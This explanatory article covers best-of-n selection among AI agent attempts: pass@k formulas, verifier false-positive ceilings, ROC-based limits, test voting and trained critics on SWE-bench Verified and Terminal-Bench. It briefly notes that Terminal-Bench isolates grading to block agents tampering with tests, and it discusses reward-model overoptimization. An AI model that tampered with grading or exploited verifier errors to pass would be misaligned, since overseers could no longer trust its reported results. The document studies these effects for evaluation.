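# Choosing among several AI agent attempts: best-of-n, verifier scores and pairwise judging

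## What does it mean to sample several attempts and choose one?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. A program called the harness or scaffold gives the model a task, runs the commands it writes and returns the output. The commands might edit files, start a server or click through a website. The loop of writing and running commands continues until the model stops or runs out of time. An *attempt*, also called a rollout or trajectory, is one complete run of this loop, including the actions, the tool outputs and the final result.

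Language models generate text partly at random, so an agent that fails at a task on one run may succeed on the next with nothing changed. *Best-of-n* sampling uses this variation by running the agent n times, ranking the results, and submitting the top one. The extra runs help only if the ranking tends to put better results first, because the person who needs the work done has no answer key to check them against.

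### One bug, several attempts

SymPy is a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `kernS` turns a line of text into a mathematical expression. A user found that the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` made the function crash, because the code used a variable called `kern` before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the bug report as an example of a well-specified repair task. Best-of-n would handle it like this:

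1. The operator sets up n fresh copies of the SymPy code, each in its own container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and software.
2. The agent works in each copy independently. It has the bug report and the code, but not the tests that will decide whether the repair counts. Typically it reproduces the crash, edits the function, runs some checks and stops.
3. The n finished attempts make up the *candidate pool*.
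4. A *verifier*, meaning any procedure that judges attempts, ranks the pool.
5. The operator submits the top-ranked attempt and throws the others away.

Suppose n is three. The first attempt gives the variable a value on every path through the function. The second catches the error and returns nothing, which stops the crash without returning the expression. The third handles this expression correctly but breaks another input that used to work. All three may well end with a message that the bug is fixed, and a verifier that only checks for the crash cannot distinguish them.

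Verifiers come in several kinds. Tests run the repaired code and check whether it behaves as it should; they may be the project's own tests or new ones that an agent writes. A trained critic is a model tuned on past attempts with known outcomes to estimate an attempt's chance of success. In prompted pointwise scoring, a general-purpose language model is prompted to grade a single attempt. In pairwise judging, a model receives two attempts in one call and either picks the better one or scores each. Groupwise judging does the same with three or more. If the judging model also produced the attempts, the procedure is called *self-verification*.

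### Four quantities

*Pass@1* is the average success rate of a single attempt. *Pass@N* is the share of tasks on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. *Selection accuracy* is the share of tasks on which the chosen attempt is correct. *Headroom* is pass@N minus pass@1, the largest possible improvement over choosing an attempt at random.

Researchers usually estimate the pass rates from a fixed stock of attempts. If c of the N attempts at a task are correct, the chance that a random handful of k contains at least one correct attempt is

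$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

and averaging this over all tasks gives pass@k, the formula that Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, adopt. With five attempts of which two are correct, it gives 0.4 for k = 1, 0.7 for k = 2 and 1 for k = 5.

A selector that picks at random scores pass@1 on average, and a perfect one scores pass@N. A bad one can do worse than random if it tends to pick a particular kind of wrong attempt. The choice makes no difference when every attempt at a task is right or every one is wrong, so the whole gap between pass@1 and pass@N comes from tasks that the agent solves on some runs and not on others.

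### Two benchmarks and how they grade

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks like the SymPy bug. Each comes from an issue that the maintainers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have resolved, so a human fix and tests for it already exist. OpenAI describes two sets of hidden tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the original code and pass once the human fix is in. For the SymPy bug, the key line asserts that `kernS` returns the right expression for the text that used to crash it. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass before and after the fix, and catch repairs that break something else. An attempt counts as correct only if it passes both sets, which would reject two of the three invented patches above.

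"Verified" refers to a screening in which 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark; 68.3% were discarded for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults. Some grading errors remained, and models have also been trained on some of the material. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but researchers who study selection have continued to use the older set. Scores on its public leaderboard are not always pass@1, because SWE-bench lists systems that sample and review several attempts alongside simple agents.

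Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work, including scientific computing, system administration, security and model training. Each task has four parts, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026): a written instruction, a container to work in, a test suite, and a reference solution that shows the task can be done. The tests check only the container's final state, not the commands the agent ran, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. Since version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team has copied the agent's output files into a separate container and run the tests there, which prevents many ways of tampering with the grading.

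Terminal-Bench scores depend heavily on the version. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1, which has 89 tasks, and 33.8% on the harder version 3.0. For version 4.0, released in August 2026, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, leaving 66, and allowed eight hours for each.

On both benchmarks, the grader checks the end result with tests that encode what a correct result is. A verifier in a best-of-n system has no access to those tests, but it can use the whole record of how the agent reached the result.

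### Why agent attempts are hard to choose between

Majority voting is a simple way to choose among solutions to a competition math problem whose answer is a whole number. The system samples, for example, a hundred solutions and submits the most common answer. This requires no judge, but it works only if more solutions reach the correct answer than any single wrong one.

Agents' tasks rarely end in a short numerical answer. Two correct patches for the SymPy bug can differ in every line, and a terminal task may call for a database, a compiled program or a CAD file. Voting is still possible for web research that ends in a short fact, but most software and terminal work requires a way to judge the quality of the attempts.

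That means reading a lot of material. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* records between about 257,000 and 342,000 tokens (word fragments) per test for the four top-ranked agents. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists 1.5 billion tokens for the full run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which would be about 4.5 million per attempt at five attempts per task. Much of that may be the same history sent back to the model at every step, but a single bad command somewhere in it can still decide the outcome.

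An agent also changes its environment as it works, by installing packages, rewriting files and altering records. Each attempt therefore needs its own copy of the environment, and a verifier must either inspect that copy or rely on the log. This form of best-of-n doesn't work when the environment can't be copied. For example, if five attempts each send a real email, all five emails have been sent before one attempt is chosen.

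*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a pair of attempts that shows how small the visible difference can be. The task, `query-optimize`, asks for a faster version of a slow database query that returns the same results, and both attempts produced a faster query. In one, the agent let the original query run for its full five minutes on the real database and compared the two outputs directly. In the other, which failed, the agent built a new database and never checked on the real one that the results matched. Speed alone would not have separated the two attempts, and the useful evidence was what the agent had checked in each.

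### The gap between finding and choosing

In 2024, Brown and colleagues split the problem into two parts. *Coverage*, their word for pass@N, is the share of problems that at least one sample solves. *Precision* is how often one can then pick out the correct samples. They found that coverage keeps growing with more samples, often by a roughly constant amount each time the number of samples doubles. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Five attempts from the DeepSeek model also solved more issues than one attempt from GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same harness, at less than a third of the cost.

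Those software results measure only coverage, because the benchmark's hidden tests selected the attempts, and a developer with a new bug doesn't have those tests. Brown and colleagues used mathematics word problems to study selection without access to the correct answers. On the MATH dataset, going from 100 to 10,000 samples of a small Llama 3 model raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried selecting answers by majority voting and with a reward model, which is a network trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement with any of these selectors was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Voting could hardly have done better, because it won't select a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand samples.

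Agents show a similar pattern. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested agents on web search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Making four attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt by about half on average. When one attempt was chosen by the agents' own verdicts, a series of pairwise comparisons or majority voting, fewer tasks were solved than that, and in some cases adding attempts made results worse. The researchers call this shortfall the verification gap.

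Better models still solve more tasks in several attempts than in one. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gain from pass@1 to pass@5 on Terminal-Bench 4 is 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The two agents have almost the same single-attempt rate, 58.2% and 57.9%, in the leaderboard figures that Snorkel AI reproduces. Adding the gains puts pass@5 at about 71% and 79%, or 47 and 52 of the 66 tasks, so with a perfect selector Fable 5.1 would solve five more tasks than GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 can solve more of the tasks but solves them less dependably, so it has more to gain from good selection. Newer models have raised the single-attempt rate somewhat, but the highest that Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists is 67.2%, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which still leaves about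 a third of runs failing.

### How much of the headroom a selector recovers

Headroom is only a ceiling, and the natural way to rate a selector is by the share of it that the selector turns into correct submissions. Kwok and colleagues provide the numbers for a worked case. They sampled five attempts per task from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 and chose among them with a prompted model that scores attempts in pairs. Pass@1 was 83.1%, pass@5 was 92.1% and selection accuracy was 86.5%:

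$$\frac{86.5 - 83.1}{92.1 - 83.1} = \frac{3.4}{9.0} \approx 38\%$$

In task counts, at least one attempt was correct on 82 of the 89 tasks. Picking at random would have got about 74 right, and the verifier got 77. On the other five of those 82 tasks, the verifier submitted a wrong attempt even though a correct one was available. The 38% is a rough figure because the counts are so small. One more correct task would have raised it to 50%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 25%.

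The same team's result on SWE-bench Verified, which covers 500 tasks, is lower. The verifier chose among three attempts per task, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The models' average success rate was 76.1%, at least one of them succeeded on 84.4% of tasks, and the verifier's choice was correct on 78.2%. The verifier therefore gained 2.1 of the 8.3 points available over the average, or 25%. Even this slightly overstates its benefit, because the average of three unequal models is an easy baseline to beat. Opus 4.5 alone scores 76.8%, so always submitting its attempt, with no judging, would have scored only 1.4 points lower than using the verifier.

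## How far can more attempts help when the verifier makes mistakes?

In both worked cases above, the verifier recovered less than half of the headroom. More attempts keep raising pass@N, but they can also add wrong answers that the verifier scores highly. The balance between these two effects often limits the success rate of the selected attempts, however many are made.

### A verifier that only accepts or rejects

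Suppose the verifier either accepts or rejects each attempt, as a test suite does. The operator runs the agent on one task until the verifier accepts an attempt, then submits that attempt. Let p be the chance that an attempt at this task is correct. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect attempts it accepts.

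Each attempt can end in three ways. With probability p·TPR it is correct and the verifier accepts it. With probability (1−p)·FPR it is wrong and the verifier accepts it anyway. Otherwise the verifier rejects it, and the operator is back where they started. Rejections therefore drop out of the calculation, and the chance that the submitted attempt is correct is

$$\frac{p\cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{p\cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

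This formula does not include the number of attempts. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts (a TPR of 0.9) and 20% of incorrect ones (an FPR of 0.2). On a task that the agent solves 30% of the time, 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or 66%, of submissions are correct. On a task that it solves 5% of the time, the share falls to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.19), or 19%, so about four in five submissions are wrong.

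The procedure also reaches its ceiling after only a few attempts. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, show that the average number of attempts until one is accepted is one divided by the denominator above. That is 2.4 attempts on the easier task and 4.3 on the harder one.

Agent systems more often run a fixed batch of N attempts. If the operator submits a random one of those the verifier accepts, and nothing when it accepts none, the success rate is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1−s)^N, where s is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula, which gives the following for the two tasks:

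| Attempts | p = 0.3: pass@N | p = 0.3: correct submission | p = 0.05: pass@N | p = 0.05: correct submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 61% | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% | 40% | 18% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 66% | 64% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 66% | 99% | 19% |

With only one attempt, the verifier lowers the success rate, because it rejects a tenth of the correct attempts and there is no other attempt to submit instead. Iyengar found the same effect in public data from a 32-billion-parameter agent on SWE-bench Verified. Submitting a single attempt only if a language model verifier gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

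The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 4.5 here. On the harder task, raising the TPR to 1 would increase the chance that an accepted attempt is correct only from 19% to 21%. Halving the FPR would raise it to 32%, and reaching 90% would take an FPR of about half a percent. Wrongly accepting an incorrect attempt ends the search, while the main effect of wrongly rejecting a correct one is another run.

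### When passing the tests is not enough

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave the first full account of this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*. They studied short programming exercises, not agent tasks, from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Both benchmarks come with a few tests per exercise, and other researchers had written extended versions with many more. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to check which solutions were actually correct. For each model, they used at least 200 solutions per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers and still passed the original tests, because they contained only whole numbers.

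The large number of samples made it possible to estimate each model's accuracy with an unlimited budget, which is the share of its accepted solutions that are correct. This share rose steadily with the model's single-attempt accuracy. For many weaker models it was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no amount of resampling against those tests could have closed the gap. Much of the effect came from exercises with limited tests.

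Whether weaker models produce more false positives depends on the measure. Stroebl and colleagues plot the share of *accepted* solutions that are correct, which is lower for weaker models. Iyengar reanalysed their data using the false positive rate as defined above, the share of *wrong* solutions that the tests accept, and found that it was higher for stronger models, rising from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A plausible explanation is that a strong model's mistakes are subtler, so the tests miss a larger share of them. But a strong model also makes fewer mistakes, so a smaller share of its accepted solutions can still be wrong. At these false positive rates, if the strong model were right 85% of the time and the weak one 10%, and the tests accepted every correct solution, about 5% of the strong model's accepted solutions would be wrong, compared with 12% of the weak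 model's.

The false positive rate therefore depends on both the agent and the verifier. An operator who upgrades the agent but keeps using the test suite's old false positive rate will probably underestimate how many wrong attempts pass the tests.

### Why the best number of attempts was often under ten

The success rates in the table never fall as attempts are added. Stroebl and colleagues nevertheless found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when they ignored the cost of computation, because their scoring penalized wrong submissions. A correct submission earned 1 point, submitting nothing earned 0, and a wrong submission lost between 0 and 8 points, to reflect the harm a hidden bug can do. When the penalty was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, and with a large enough penalty the best limit was zero.

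The other ingredient is that exercises differ in difficulty. An appendix to the paper models this with two kinds of exercise, using values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The model solves easy exercises 87% of the time and hard ones 13%, 58% of exercises are easy, and the tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values allow a step-by-step calculation:

1. Before any attempt, the chance that the exercise is hard is 42%. If the tests accept the first solution, it is correct with probability 84%.
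2. If the tests reject the first solution, the exercise is probably a hard one, with the chance now at 83%. An acceptance on the second attempt is correct with probability 58%.
3. After two rejections the chance of a hard exercise is 97%, and an acceptance on the third attempt is more likely wrong than right, at 42% correct.

If a wrong submission does as much harm as a correct one does good, the operator should stop after two attempts. A long run of rejections is evidence that the task is too hard for the agent, so the next attempt the verifier accepts is more likely to be wrong.

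This argument for stopping applies only when wrong answers are penalized. SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench give both incorrect and empty attempts a zero, so a benchmark score can keep rising slowly while the share of wrong submissions grows. Even with a penalty, the best number of attempts was not low for every model. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong submissions rose more gradually, and the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty was small.

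### From verdicts to scores

Most selectors for agents give each attempt a score and submit the highest. A score can serve as many different yes/no verifiers, depending on the cut-off. An operator could accept everything above 50 out of 100, or above 90, or above 99. Each cut-off has its own true and false positive rates. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every cut-off gives the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). It runs from the bottom left corner, where the cut-off is so strict that nothing passes, to the top right, where everything passes.

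Best-of-n has no explicit cut-off, but the winner among 100 attempts usually comes from somewhere near the top 1% of scores, so a larger pool works like a stricter cut-off. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, turn this into a theorem. If the curve starts at the corner and is smooth there, with slope m, then the accuracy of best-of-n on a given task approaches

$$\frac{m\,p}{m\,p + (1-p)}$$

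as the pool grows. This is the earlier ceiling with m in place of TPR/FPR. The slope is the number of times more likely a correct attempt is than an incorrect one to land among the very highest scores. On a task with p = 0.3, a slope of 4.5 gives the familiar 66%, and a slope of 20 gives 90%. A slope of 1 gives 30%, no better than choosing at random, and a slope of 0.5 gives 18%.

The limit therefore doesn't depend on how well a verifier sorts mediocre attempts from bad ones. If some correct attempts score higher than any incorrect one can, accuracy approaches 100%. For scores on a coarse scale, Iyengar shows that the limit is the share of correct attempts among those in the highest category that any attempt reaches. If a judge gives full marks to one wrong attempt for every two correct ones, the limit on that task is 67%.

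A verifier's accuracy on small pools of attempts reveals little about its limit on larger ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any verifier with a ceiling below 100%, there are others that perform almost identically up to a chosen pool size, but whose accuracy then rises to 100% or falls to zero as the pool grows. They saw a milder divergence on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters chose equally well from a few solutions but differed noticeably with larger pools. A developer who finds no difference between two verifiers with three attempts per task therefore can't assume they will perform equally well with 30.

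The same sensitivity appears with software agents. Iyengar used a small labelled sample to forecast how often picking the highest-scoring attempt would succeed on SWE-bench Verified. The forecast was 5 points too high when it used the measured extremes of the score distribution, and 7 points too low when it used those of a normal curve instead.

### Pairwise accuracy and selection accuracy

Researchers often summarise a verifier by its pairwise accuracy, the chance that a random correct attempt outscores a random incorrect one. With ties counted as half, this equals the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Best-of-N accuracy is a different measure, which *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines separately.

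For a pool of two attempts, the only thing one needs to know about the verifier is its pairwise accuracy (AUROC). Selection succeeds if both attempts are correct, or if exactly one is correct and the verifier ranks it first, so the success rate is p² + 2p(1−p)·AUROC, where p is the success rate of a single attempt. With p = 0.3 and a pairwise accuracy of 78%, selection succeeds 42% of the time, compared with 30% for a single attempt.

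In a larger pool a lone correct attempt has to beat every wrong one. How often it does so depends on the shape of the score distributions. A common assumption is that correct and incorrect scores follow two normal curves of equal width, with the correct one shifted up by d. A pairwise accuracy of 78% corresponds to a shift of about 1.09 standard deviations. The chance that one correct attempt outscores k incorrect ones is then

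$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^k\,dx$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution. The result is 52% when the correct attempt is one of five (k = 4) and 29% when it is one of 16 (k = 15). A verifier that sounds fairly good in pairs finds the one correct attempt among five only about half the time.

The correct attempt has the same score in every comparison, so the comparisons aren't independent. If it scores well, it tends to beat all the incorrect attempts. Multiplying the 78% pairwise figure by itself therefore gives too low a chance of winning every comparison. It would give 37% for four comparisons and 2% for fifteen.

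Other distributions with the same pairwise accuracy lead to very different results:

| Verifier (pairwise accuracy 78% in each case) | One correct among 5 | One correct among 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% of wrong attempts outscore every correct one | 37% | 2% |
| Two normal curves of equal width | 52% | 29% |
| 22% of correct attempts score below every wrong one | 78% | 78% |
| For comparison: random choice | 20% | 6% |

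The verifier in the top row gives high scores to a particular kind of wrong attempt, and a pool of 16 nearly always contains at least one of that kind. The verifier in the third row scores some correct attempts too low but never scores a wrong one too high, so adding wrong attempts doesn't make its choices worse. Both verifiers have an AUROC of 0.78, so reporting only that figure would hide the difference.

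The figures of 52% for five attempts and 29% for 16 both assume exactly one correct attempt. A larger pool usually contains more correct attempts, so the drop does not mean that 16 attempts are worse than five. With the two normal curves, the slope at the strict end of the ROC curve is infinite, so best-of-n would approach 100% as n grows on any task the agent can solve at all. That optimistic limit depends on the assumed shape of the curves, which real scores may not follow.

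A pairwise figure is also misleading if it mixes tasks. On the SWE-bench Verified data, Iyengar measured an AUROC of 0.79 when comparing attempts across all tasks but 0.75 within a task. The verifier tends to give higher scores on easier tasks, which helps it distinguish a success on one task from a failure on another, but best-of-n only compares attempts at the same task.

### When a larger pool lowers quality

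With the verifier in the top row of the table, more attempts eventually reduce selection accuracy. On a task with p = 0.3, accuracy is 30% for one attempt, 42% for two and 44% for three, then falls to 38% for five and 19% for ten. From seven attempts on, the operator would do better to make one attempt and skip the verifier. The first few extra attempts mostly add correct solutions, but later ones mostly raise the chance of drawing an incorrect one that the verifier scores highly.

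Dorner and colleagues show that when each attempt is either right or wrong, accuracy can fall as the pool grows only if the verifier's ROC curve is not concave. Such a curve gets steeper somewhere as the score threshold is lowered, which means that in some range of scores, higher-scoring attempts are less likely to be correct than lower-scoring ones.

Researchers knew the pattern from chatbot training before anyone applied it to agents. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a substitute for human judgement. They treated one large reward model as the truth, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then selected responses with the small models. As n grew, true quality rose at first and later fell, following

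$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly it turns into a loss, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. The distance d grows slowly, from 0.9 at five attempts to 1.4 at 16 and 2.4 at 1,000. Agent pools therefore stay near the start of the curve, but a poor enough verifier could put the peak there too.

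Gao and colleagues show that if the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, a higher score always means higher expected quality. The noise only makes the gain in quality smaller than the gain in score. Since they observed a fall, the errors must have had extreme values more often than a normal distribution allows, or have favoured certain bad responses.

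Even rare verifier errors can make additional attempts harmful. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse verifiers whose squared error is small on average over the responses a model typically produces. Such a verifier can still make large errors on unusual responses. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is badly wrong but gets a near-perfect score. An attempt like this will appear in 0.5% of pools of five and 63% of pools of 1,000, and the verifier will probably select it from the larger pool. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can be as good as any method if the model is likely enough to produce good responses and the operator chooses n well, but that its guarantee breaks down when n is too large. In their experiments on GSM8K with a public reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. With their alternative method, which stops pursuing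 higher scores beyond a set point, accuracy levelled off instead.

These guarantees concern worst cases and depend on how one measures the verifier's error. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) re-examines, under different assumptions, whether best-of-n is inferior. It is safer for agent developers to measure selection accuracy at the pool size they intend to use.

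### Errors that attempts share

The resampling ceiling and the ROC results apply to one task at a time. They assume that each attempt is independent and equally likely to be correct, and that the verifier's errors are independent across attempts. Putting benchmark-wide averages into the formulas breaks the assumption of equal chances, because some tasks are harder than others. In mathematics data that Iyengar analysed, a small Llama 3 model had an average success rate of 27% per attempt. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them at least once. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

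The assumption that errors are independent is the more doubtful one for agents. All the attempts at a task start from the same files and instructions, so several may go wrong in the same way. In the `query-optimize` example, a verifier that doesn't notice the missing check on the real database will make the same mistake on every attempt that skipped the check.

Shared errors can raise the average success rate. Suppose all the wrong attempts at a task contain the same mistake and receive the same score. A single correct attempt then has only one score to beat, so a verifier with 78% pairwise accuracy picks it 78% of the time, whether there are five attempts or 16. With independent normal scores, the rates were 52% for five attempts and 29% for 16. But on the other 22% of such tasks, the shared mistake outscores the correct attempt, and adding more attempts with that mistake does not change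 the result.

Judging the same attempt repeatedly does not remove an error of this kind either, because averaging reduces only random error. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language model judges. An operator can roughly gauge the problem on a sample of tasks with known outcomes, by checking whether the verifier's mistakes are scattered across tasks or recur on the same few. If they are scattered, the verifier may still choose correctly from a fresh pool of attempts. If the same tasks fail every time, the operator needs a verifier that uses different evidence.

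## How do verifiers score agent attempts one at a time?

Verifiers mostly score software agents' attempts with tests, trained critics or both. Tests score an attempt by how many it passes, and critics score it by estimating its chance of success.

Most results in this section are SWE-bench Verified scores from 2025 and early 2026, and newer agents have overtaken them. Claude Opus 4.5 solves 76.8% of the tasks in a single attempt, more than any system below achieves by selecting from many attempts, so the improvement over a single attempt is more informative than the final score.

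### Existing tests and new ones

The simplest check is to run the project's existing tests, known as regression tests. A patch that makes one of them fail has probably broken something. In the SymPy example, these tests could catch the third patch if one of them covers the input that patch breaks. They usually can't show whether the bug is gone, because they passed while it was there.

A model has to write new tests for that, and their value depends on what they check. The second patch, which returns nothing, would pass a test that only checks whether `kernS` crashes but fail one that compares the output with the right expression.

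Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, combine the two kinds of test in one score. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model as a testing agent, which explores the code, looks at the existing tests and writes a script with ten new ones. Let R be a patch's score on the regression tests and T the number of new tests it passes. The score of patch k is then

$$s_k^{\text{tests}} = \begin{cases} T_k & \text{if } R_k = \max_j R_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

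A patch gets zero if it does worse on the regression tests than the best patch in the pool, however many new tests it passes. Jain and colleagues used this score to choose among 26 attempts by their own repair agent. The agent solved 34.4% of tasks in one attempt, and selection raised this to 43.7%. At least one of the 26 attempts was correct on 64.4% of tasks, so selecting with the tests achieved about 31% of the possible improvement over a single attempt.

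### Letting attempts test each other

A generated test may be wrong, so some systems pool the tests from many attempts. In *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet made ten attempts at each task. Each time, it wrote an edit and a test script, ran the script, and revised both based on what happened. The researchers then ran all ten scripts on all ten edits and scored each edit by the number of scripts it passed, a method they call majority voting with tests. Unlike voting on a final answer, this method works even when no two edits are alike.

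Passing the script from its own attempt is weak evidence that an edit is correct, because a model that misreads the bug report will probably make the same mistake in the edit and the script. Scripts from other attempts may expose the mistake, but if most attempts misread the report in the same way, the vote will favour a wrong edit.

Ehrlich and colleagues compared this vote with several ways of having a model choose:

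| How the edit was chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 45.8% |
| A model compares all ten edits | 52.0% |
| Voting with tests | 53.0% |
| Voting picks three edits, a model compares them | 55.6% |
| As above, and the model can write and run more tests | 57.4% |
| Perfect selector | 69.8% |

Voting with tests alone scored 53.0% and recovered 30% of the headroom. The full procedure scored 57.4%, the figure the system is known for, and recovered 48%. Its last step shows a model three edits together and lets it write tests to tell them apart, so the 57.4% isn't a result of separate scoring alone.

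The same last step can choose among patches from different systems. In January 2025, Ehrlich and colleagues pooled their own submissions with those of the top four systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. With only five patches per task, they skipped the vote and had the model compare all five. It chose a correct patch on 66.2% of tasks, compared with 62.8% for the best of the five systems and 60.9% for a random pick. But at least one patch was correct on 80.8% of tasks, so the model achieved only 27% of the possible improvement over a random pick.

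Such cross-testing can also help choose or improve the tests. Salesforce's *TEX* runs each agent's patch against every agent's test script and returns the results to the agents for another round. On a test-writing benchmark, Salesforce chose which script to submit by majority vote over the same kind of results, which raised the score by about 3%.

### When tests don't separate the attempts

Jain and colleagues studied why their test-based score stopped improving as they added attempts. For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Two kinds of test didn't help to choose between patches. Many tests passed on the original code, which means they didn't reproduce the bug, and many others failed even on the human fix, usually because the test itself had an error.

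Jain and colleagues call a test toxic if an incorrect patch passes it and a correct one fails it. Toxic tests were rare overall, but on a small group of tasks they made up as much as 10% of the generated tests. When few of the other tests distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones, one or two toxic tests can put an incorrect patch first.

### Critics that answer yes or no

A trained critic doesn't need to run any code. Researchers collect agent attempts at tasks with known tests, run the tests to label each attempt as correct or incorrect, and then fine-tune a language model to predict the label. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, use a common recipe. The model reads the whole attempt, including the tool outputs, and answers with a single word, yes or no. The training loss is the standard one for language models, applied only to that word:

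$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(\text{correct label} \mid \text{attempt})$$

The loss is small when the model gives the right word a high probability. To score a new attempt, the system reads off the probabilities of the two words and computes

$$s = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Jain and colleagues built their critic the same way from a 14-billion-parameter model. With 26 attempts, it reached 42.8%, about the same as their tests.

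The SWE-RM critic has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. Shum and colleagues trained it on attempts by Qwen3-Coder models and Claude 4 at tasks from several public collections, with two correct attempts for every incorrect one. When they used fewer than about 5,000 training examples, selection could get worse as the number of attempts to choose from grew, which they attribute to incorrect attempts occasionally getting very high scores. With 25,000 examples, selection generally improved with more attempts. Increasing the training set to 100,000 examples improved selection little, but it made the scores better estimates of the chance of success.

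Shum and colleagues compared their critic with four older verifiers, two that run generated tests and two that are trained critics. They used 32 attempts per task from each of two Qwen models. The AUROC columns compare attempts across all tasks, not only within each one.

| Verifier | Flash: tasks solved | Flash: AUROC | Max: tasks solved | Max: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single attempt) | 51.6% | – | 67.0% | – |
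| Agentless tests | 52.6% | – | 65.0% | – |
| DeepSWE tests | 54.6% | – | 67.6% | – |
| SWE-Gym critic | 51.2% | 0.776 | 65.4% | 0.752 |
| DeepSWE critic | 53.2% | 0.758 | 66.2% | 0.740 |
| SWE-RM critic | 62.0% | 0.783 | 74.6% | 0.768 |

When choosing among 32 attempts by the stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-Max, three of the four older verifiers led to fewer solved tasks than making a single attempt.

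The table also confirms that a verifier's AUROC is a poor guide to how well it selects. On the Flash model's attempts, the SWE-Gym critic's AUROC was within 0.01 of SWE-RM's, but the solve rate of the attempts it selected was 10.8 points lower. Two early versions of SWE-RM had quite different AUROCs, 0.764 and 0.669, but improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points.

Much of SWE-RM's advantage may come from reading long attempts in full. Earlier critics were mostly limited to about 32,000 tokens, while SWE-RM can read 256,000. When Shum and colleagues limited their critic to 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of attempts, and selection accuracy was 67.4%. With 128,000 tokens, it could score 99.5% of them, and accuracy rose to 73.0%. With the full 256,000, accuracy reached 74.4%.

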